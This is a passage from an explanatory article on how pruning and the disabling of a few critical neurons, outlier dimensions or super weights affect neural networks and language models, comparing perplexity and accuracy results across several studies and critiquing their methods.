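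The pruned networks had only 25 epochs of retraining after their final selection. In another test, Li and colleagues extended the retraining of a pruned ResNet-18 from 25 to 100 epochs, which lowered its error by 0.97 points. With equal training, the pruned networks might therefore have led by up to a point, still much less than the five-point advantage in VGG-16.

Lubana and Dick's experiments with a single round of pruning are also close to training from scratch, because they removed most of the networks' filters after only one epoch of training. VGG-13 lost 65% of its filters and about 89% of its weights. After the remaining 159 epochs, it was 1.73 points less accurate than the intact network if the smallest filters were removed first, but 5.60 points less accurate if every layer lost the same share of its filters.

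These results suggest that small networks can learn almost as well as large ones if their layers have suitable widths. The half-width VGG-16 lost the same share of every layer, which was also a poor choice in VGG-13. Li and colleagues searched for good widths, and the ranking by size produced them indirectly. But the experiments used different networks, datasets and amounts of training, and none trained networks from random weights while varying only the widths.

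Removing connections instead of neurons avoids this problem because every layer can keep its full width. Lo and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* (2022), which found that networks with many connections missing at random could match complete ones when trained from scratch, particularly if the networks were large. Those networks therefore didn't need their connections chosen by importance, but the result doesn't show how many neurons they needed.

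## A handful of critical neurons in language models

Some language models collapse when only three of their neurons crash. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models and found a small set of critical neurons in each. Such wide gaps in accuracy between critical and random failures seem to suggest that the models do their work with very few neurons. But the gaps could also arise because later layers rely on one large signal, in which case they would be weak evidence of how much capacity a model needs.

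A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token by a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list twice. The first addition comes from attention, which draws on other tokens. The second comes from a small network called an MLP, which expands the list, applies an activation function and compresses the result back to the original length. The compressing step, called the down projection, contains most of the critical neurons found so far. Each position in the list is called a dimension, or channel, and the positions stay in the same order from layer to layer.

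### Perplexity instead of accuracy

Accuracy suits a task with one right answer, but many words can reasonably follow "The weather today is". A model that expects "sunny" hasn't made a mistake if the text continues with "cold". Researchers therefore measure how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) )

T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity is better. Measuring it requires no separate labels, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

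Accuracy stops falling at chance, but perplexity has no upper limit. Guessing uniformly gives a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and a model that is confidently wrong does worse than that. Perplexity is also the exponential of the loss, so a moderate rise in loss can look enormous. The damage in orders of magnitude is

Δ = log₁₀(PPL_damaged / PPL_intact)

and the gap between targeted and random failure becomes Δ_targeted − Δ_random.

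### Outlier dimensions in BERT

An early case came from BERT, a family of transformers that fill in missing words. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalisation, which rescales its list of numbers to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions where both the factor and the bias were unusually large or small in many layers. BERT-base has two such outliers among its 768 dimensions. The researchers disabled them by setting the factors and biases for both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 weights.

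The table shows the loss on Wikipedia text. The random figures are averages over 1,000 draws of the same number of ordinary dimensions.

| Model | Intact | Random dimensions disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |

Targeted disabling raised RoBERTa's perplexity from about 7 to 2,600. Each random draw disabled the same kind of weights in the same layers as the targeted test, so differences between layers can't explain the gap between targeted and random results.

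### Finding critical neurons with noise

Qin and colleagues search for critical neurons in four steps.

1. Run a 30-token passage from Wikipedia through the model and record every neuron's output.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the passage at the model's input, and record the outputs again. Do this for 100 noisy copies.
3. Score each neuron by how much the noise changes its output on average.
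4. Mask the top-ranked neuron by setting its output to zero, then the top two, then the top three, until perplexity is at least ten times that of the intact model.

The score for neuron s is

Imp(s) = (1/K) · Σ_i |A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy copy i)|

where A_s is the neuron's output and K is the number of noisy copies. Like the ranking by average output that Ruospo and colleagues used, it ignores how much the neuron affects the loss. Qin and colleagues describe step 4 as a greedy search for the smallest critical set, but it only works down a fixed list. A smaller set could exist if a harmless neuron ranks above a critical one.

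The choice of passage hardly affects which neurons are found. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16 passages in five languages all led to the same three neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, passages of fewer than ten tokens led to between 10 and 39 neurons instead of the usual seven. The critical neurons also stay the same when developers train a model further. Masking the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B raised the perplexity of two earlier models in the family above 20 million.

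### How many neurons it takes

The number of neurons needed for a tenfold rise in perplexity varied between models, and so did the damage. These results are for text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.18 | 1,760,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 7.69 | 2,390 |
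| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |

Disrupting critical neurons raised perplexity by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a little over three in Qwen2.5-72B. The paper's abstract combines these results when it says that a model with 72 billion weights can collapse, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Gemma's increase looks less extreme when measured as loss, which rose from 2.3 to about 50 per token.

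Qwen2.5-32B hardly collapsed. Masking 45 neurons raised its perplexity less than fourteenfold, and even masking 1,000 raised it less than a hundredfold. Qin and colleagues chose the tenfold threshold partly because their search found no critical set in this model at higher thresholds.

The share of neurons that are critical is harder to establish than their number. The paper reports more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, and its published rates imply about 51 million in Qwen2.5-0.5B, or only about ten weights per neuron in the smaller model. A neuron in a fully connected layer has one weight for each input, and even in BERT-base each layer receives 768 inputs. The total must therefore include something other than ordinary neurons. It might count a neuron's output separately for each token of a text, but the paper doesn't define "neuron". In slides for a 2026 conference, Qin and colleagues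 describe the critical neurons as about 10⁻⁸ of the model's parameters, but three out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The error doesn't change the main result. Even if the true total for Qwen2.5-72B were 200 times smaller, three neurons would still be only about one in every two million.

### The random controls

In three models with about 70 billion weights, Qin and colleagues also masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. Averaged over ten draws, perplexity rose gradually. Masking neurons ranked by the size of their outputs or by the gradient of perplexity sometimes did more harm than masking random ones, but it caused no collapse comparable to that from the noise ranking.

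They ran further random tests on particular parts of three small models, with 100 draws for each. Masking 100 neurons in the up projection, which expands the list at the start of the MLP, raised average perplexity by less than 3%. Masking 1,000 raised the average for Llama-3.2-1B from 18 to 113, with a standard deviation of 191. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few draws caused most of the increase, so the up projection probably has some important neurons or combinations of its own.

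The noise score doesn't work equally well everywhere. In the attention modules of Llama-3.2-1B, masking the 1,000 top-ranked neurons raised perplexity less (to 24) than masking 1,000 random ones (to 28 on average).

None of these tests of individual parts masked random neurons in the down projection, where most of the critical ones are. Masking a neuron there removes a number that the MLP would have added directly to the list for all later layers, whereas masking one in the up projection removes only one of many inputs to the down projection. A layer-matched control would mask three or four random neurons in the same down projections. The BERT results suggest that this would do little harm, but they come from older models and a different component.

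### Sudden collapse

In two small models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four.

| Critical neurons masked | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,586,000 | 387,000 |

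The jump is just as clear in the loss as in perplexity, which exaggerates jumps because it is the exponential of the loss. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking all four neurons together raised the loss by 11.4, more than 120 times the sum of the effects of masking each one alone.

In the table, any one of the four neurons can keep the model working, so they are backups for one another, the OR group that Chen and colleagues describe. This contradicts Qin and colleagues, who explain the collapse by a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends critically on the others. In such a circuit, losing one neuron should disable the rest.

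Random failures rarely eliminate such a group. At f = 10%, all four neurons crash in one case in 10,000, while a single irreplaceable neuron crashes in one case in ten. Backups therefore widen the gap by protecting the model against random failures but not targeted ones.

### Super weights

Some models fail after losing a single weight in a down projection, which is only part of a neuron. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. It multiplies an already large input and so puts a very large value, or spike, into one dimension of the list. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for these spikes. According to hongqinlab's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2026), a blog summary of their paper, affected models often have between one and six super weights. Removing the super weight of Llama-7B does more harm than removing thousands of the model's other large outliers.

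In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment at the positions Yu and colleagues published. They measured perplexity and accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy has science questions, usually with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Winogrande has two options, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
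|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → ∞ | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → ∞ | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

They then removed the two largest weights from each of five other models. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy on both tests changed by less than half a point. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, but removing them had almost no effect. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which weights are critical, as it was in the image classifiers.

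This is better evidence against the ranking than for Subramanian and colleagues' claim that not all language models get worse when they lose super weights. Qin and colleagues had found critical neurons in three of the five models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). Removing two weights might also not have been enough, even at the right positions, because masking any two critical neurons in either Llama model does little harm.

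Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, provide stronger evidence that some models lack super weights. The company blog post *language models are getting harder to kill* reports activation spikes in every model of this type that was tested. After the testers removed the weights responsible, every model except Qwen3-MoE still wrote coherent text, so a spike is not enough to make a weight critical. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that models that process both images and text can also collapse when a few neurons are disabled.

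### When perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy disagree

OLMo-7B kept most of its multiple-choice ability although its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. It retained about 73% of its advantage over random guessing on ARC-Easy and 70% on Winogrande. Phi-3-mini had a much lower perplexity than OLMo-7B after the damage but retained only about 16% of its advantage on ARC-Easy.

A damaged model can stay accurate despite a large rise in perplexity because of how the questions are scored. For each question, Subramanian and colleagues compared the perplexity of the listed answers and counted the one with the lowest as the model's choice. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a perplexity of 5 and each of the three wrong ones a perplexity of 10. If damage multiplies all four by 4,000, the model still picks the right answer, although it would almost never write that answer unprompted.

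Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that OLMo-7B kept more of its accuracy than OLMo-1B because of its larger capacity. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large as OLMo-7B, and both fell to chance. The damage in OLMo-7B may instead have affected all the options more evenly.

Benchmarks that require a written answer can give the opposite impression. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, three models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on seven benchmarks after masking. Two of these are multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score above zero. The damaged models scored zero because they produced strings of symbols, and one of the tests accepted only answers written as "The answer is (X)". These scores show that the models could no longer write, but they don't measure whether the models could still tell a right answer from a wrong one.

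The scores on two other benchmarks measure form more than correctness. For programming, Qin and colleagues counted how often they could extract code from the response, whether or not it worked. On the MGSM mathematics benchmark, they looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as "first" and "therefore".

The same damage can therefore produce very different gaps in accuracy and in perplexity. A developer needs to measure perplexity or test written answers if the model has to write text, but could rely on accuracy if it only ranks fixed options.

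### What the large signals may do

Qin and colleagues suggest that critical neurons are information bottlenecks, because the down projection compresses a long list into a shorter one. This explains why the location might matter, but not why three or four outputs matter so much more than the others in the same projection.

In other explanations, the large values play a supporting role. Yu and colleagues linked super weights to the suppression of stop words (common words such as "the"). A large value in one dimension could also mark a token as an attention sink. An attention module has to distribute a fixed total of attention, so when no token is relevant, it can put the surplus on a sink, a token that has little effect and is often the first in the text. Without the mark, the surplus would go to other tokens and distort their lists.

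In the most informative test, Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' outputs by different factors instead of removing them, and measured perplexity.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,000 | 21,900 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving the signals from these neurons had little effect, and reversing their sign did far less harm than removing them. If the signals carried detailed information about the text, reversing them should have done at least as much harm as removing them. The later layers seem to depend on there being a large value in these positions, and much less on its exact size.

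Normalisation may be part of the reason. Many transformers divide each list by the typical size of its entries before using it. Suppose a list has 2,047 entries of size 1 and one entry of 1,000. The typical size, measured as the root mean square, is about 22. If the large entry is set to zero, the typical size falls to about 1, and every other entry is about 22 times as large after the division as it would have been. Reversing the sign of the large entry leaves the typical size unchanged.

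Qin and colleagues argue against this explanation, but their evidence is weak. When they removed the normalisation at one position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, masking the critical neurons still gave perplexities between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, but the other normalisation steps were still active. They also report that the normalisation values did not change at all in any layer. Masking alters what later layers receive, so this result suggests that they compared the fixed weights of the normalisation step instead of the values it computed. They did rule out rounding errors by showing that the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision.

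### One channel in two similar models

LLaDA-8B, which was trained as a diffusion language model, provides a clearer example of a large signal. It starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture, writes one token after another. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found a single channel in LLaDA-8B that stays very large for every token through the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as the next largest outlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest channel changes at almost every layer.

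Removing the largest channel from each model reduced accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0% in LLaDA-8B and from 83% to 79% in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked about the price of glasses, the altered LLaDA-8B repeated the word "buy". The small drop in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't prove that it has no critical set, because several channels could back each other up.

Conzelmann and colleagues compare LLaDA's large channel to a constant bias. They found that the model's other channels are unusually redundant, and that LLaDA tolerates compression better than Llama-3.1-8B. When they stored the weights with only three bits each, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 1.8 points in LLaDA-8B and by 64.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed half the weights, LLaDA-8B scored almost twice as high as Llama-3.1-8B. Their pruning method spares weights connected to the large channel,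 so the pruning comparison resembles a least-important-first curve.

LLaDA-8B is therefore extremely sensitive to one channel but has a lot of spare capacity. Training seems to be the cause. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two small models identically except for the objective, and attribute the unusual layers and the resistance to compression to the diffusion objective. DREAM-7B is a diffusion model that started from the weights of an ordinary language model, and its layers resemble the original model's.

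### Whether such a gap measures capacity

A constant signal can create an extreme gap between the two accuracy curves in any network without doing useful work. In a network where every neuron matters a little, an engineer could add one neuron that always outputs 100, give it a weight of 0.5 into every neuron of the next layer, and lower those neurons' biases by 50 to compensate. The network would compute exactly what it did before. But if the new neuron crashed, every sum in the next layer would drop by 50, and ReLU neurons whose sums had been below 50 would output zero. The new neuron would be the most critical one in the network, although the engineer could safely delete it by raising the biases again.

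Replacing a neuron's output with its average would reveal this case, because the replacement wouldn't change a constant neuron's output. Qin and colleagues report only masking and rescaling. Their critical neurons can't be strictly constant, since a neuron whose output never changed would score zero on their noise test. In models that generate text one token at a time, large values usually appear only at particular tokens or positions, so the averaging test would need a separate average for each.

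Retraining gives more direct evidence that a network can do without such signals. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base for language tasks and then disabled its two outlier dimensions, which lowered scores by between 8.6 and 44.1 points. Disabling two random dimensions instead had almost no effect on most tasks. When the researchers disabled the outlier dimensions before that training, scores fell by no more than 2.9 points. The other 766 dimensions were enough for almost the same performance once the network could adapt during training.

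The outliers may still carry some information about the text. Disabling one of them after training lowered the score on a sentence-similarity test by 23.4 points but the score on a grammar test by only 2.2. Disabling the other lowered the similarity score by 4.4 points and the grammar score by 22.2. If the outliers only kept the model running, disabling either one would probably have affected the two tests more evenly.

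Super weights also seem to contribute little to a model's ability to learn something new. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training only 4,096 random weights in the same down projections instead raised accuracy from the initial 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. Training small additions to the attention modules, while leaving all the down projections unchanged, raised it to 66.9%.

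The gap does not vary with model size in any regular way across the Qwen2.5 models, though it should if it measured needed capacity. Disabling 4 neurons raised perplexity tenfold in the model with 14 billion weights, while the same rise took 45 neurons in the 32-billion model and 3 in the 72-billion model. By this measure, the 32-billion model would depend much less on a few neurons than either the smaller or the larger model.

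Random failures are more informative about the ordinary neurons than about the critical ones. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct broke down when nearly 10% of its neurons failed at random. If its critical set consists of four neurons that back each other up, as in the smaller Llama models, failures at that rate would almost never have removed all four. The model must then have broken down because it lost too many other neurons.
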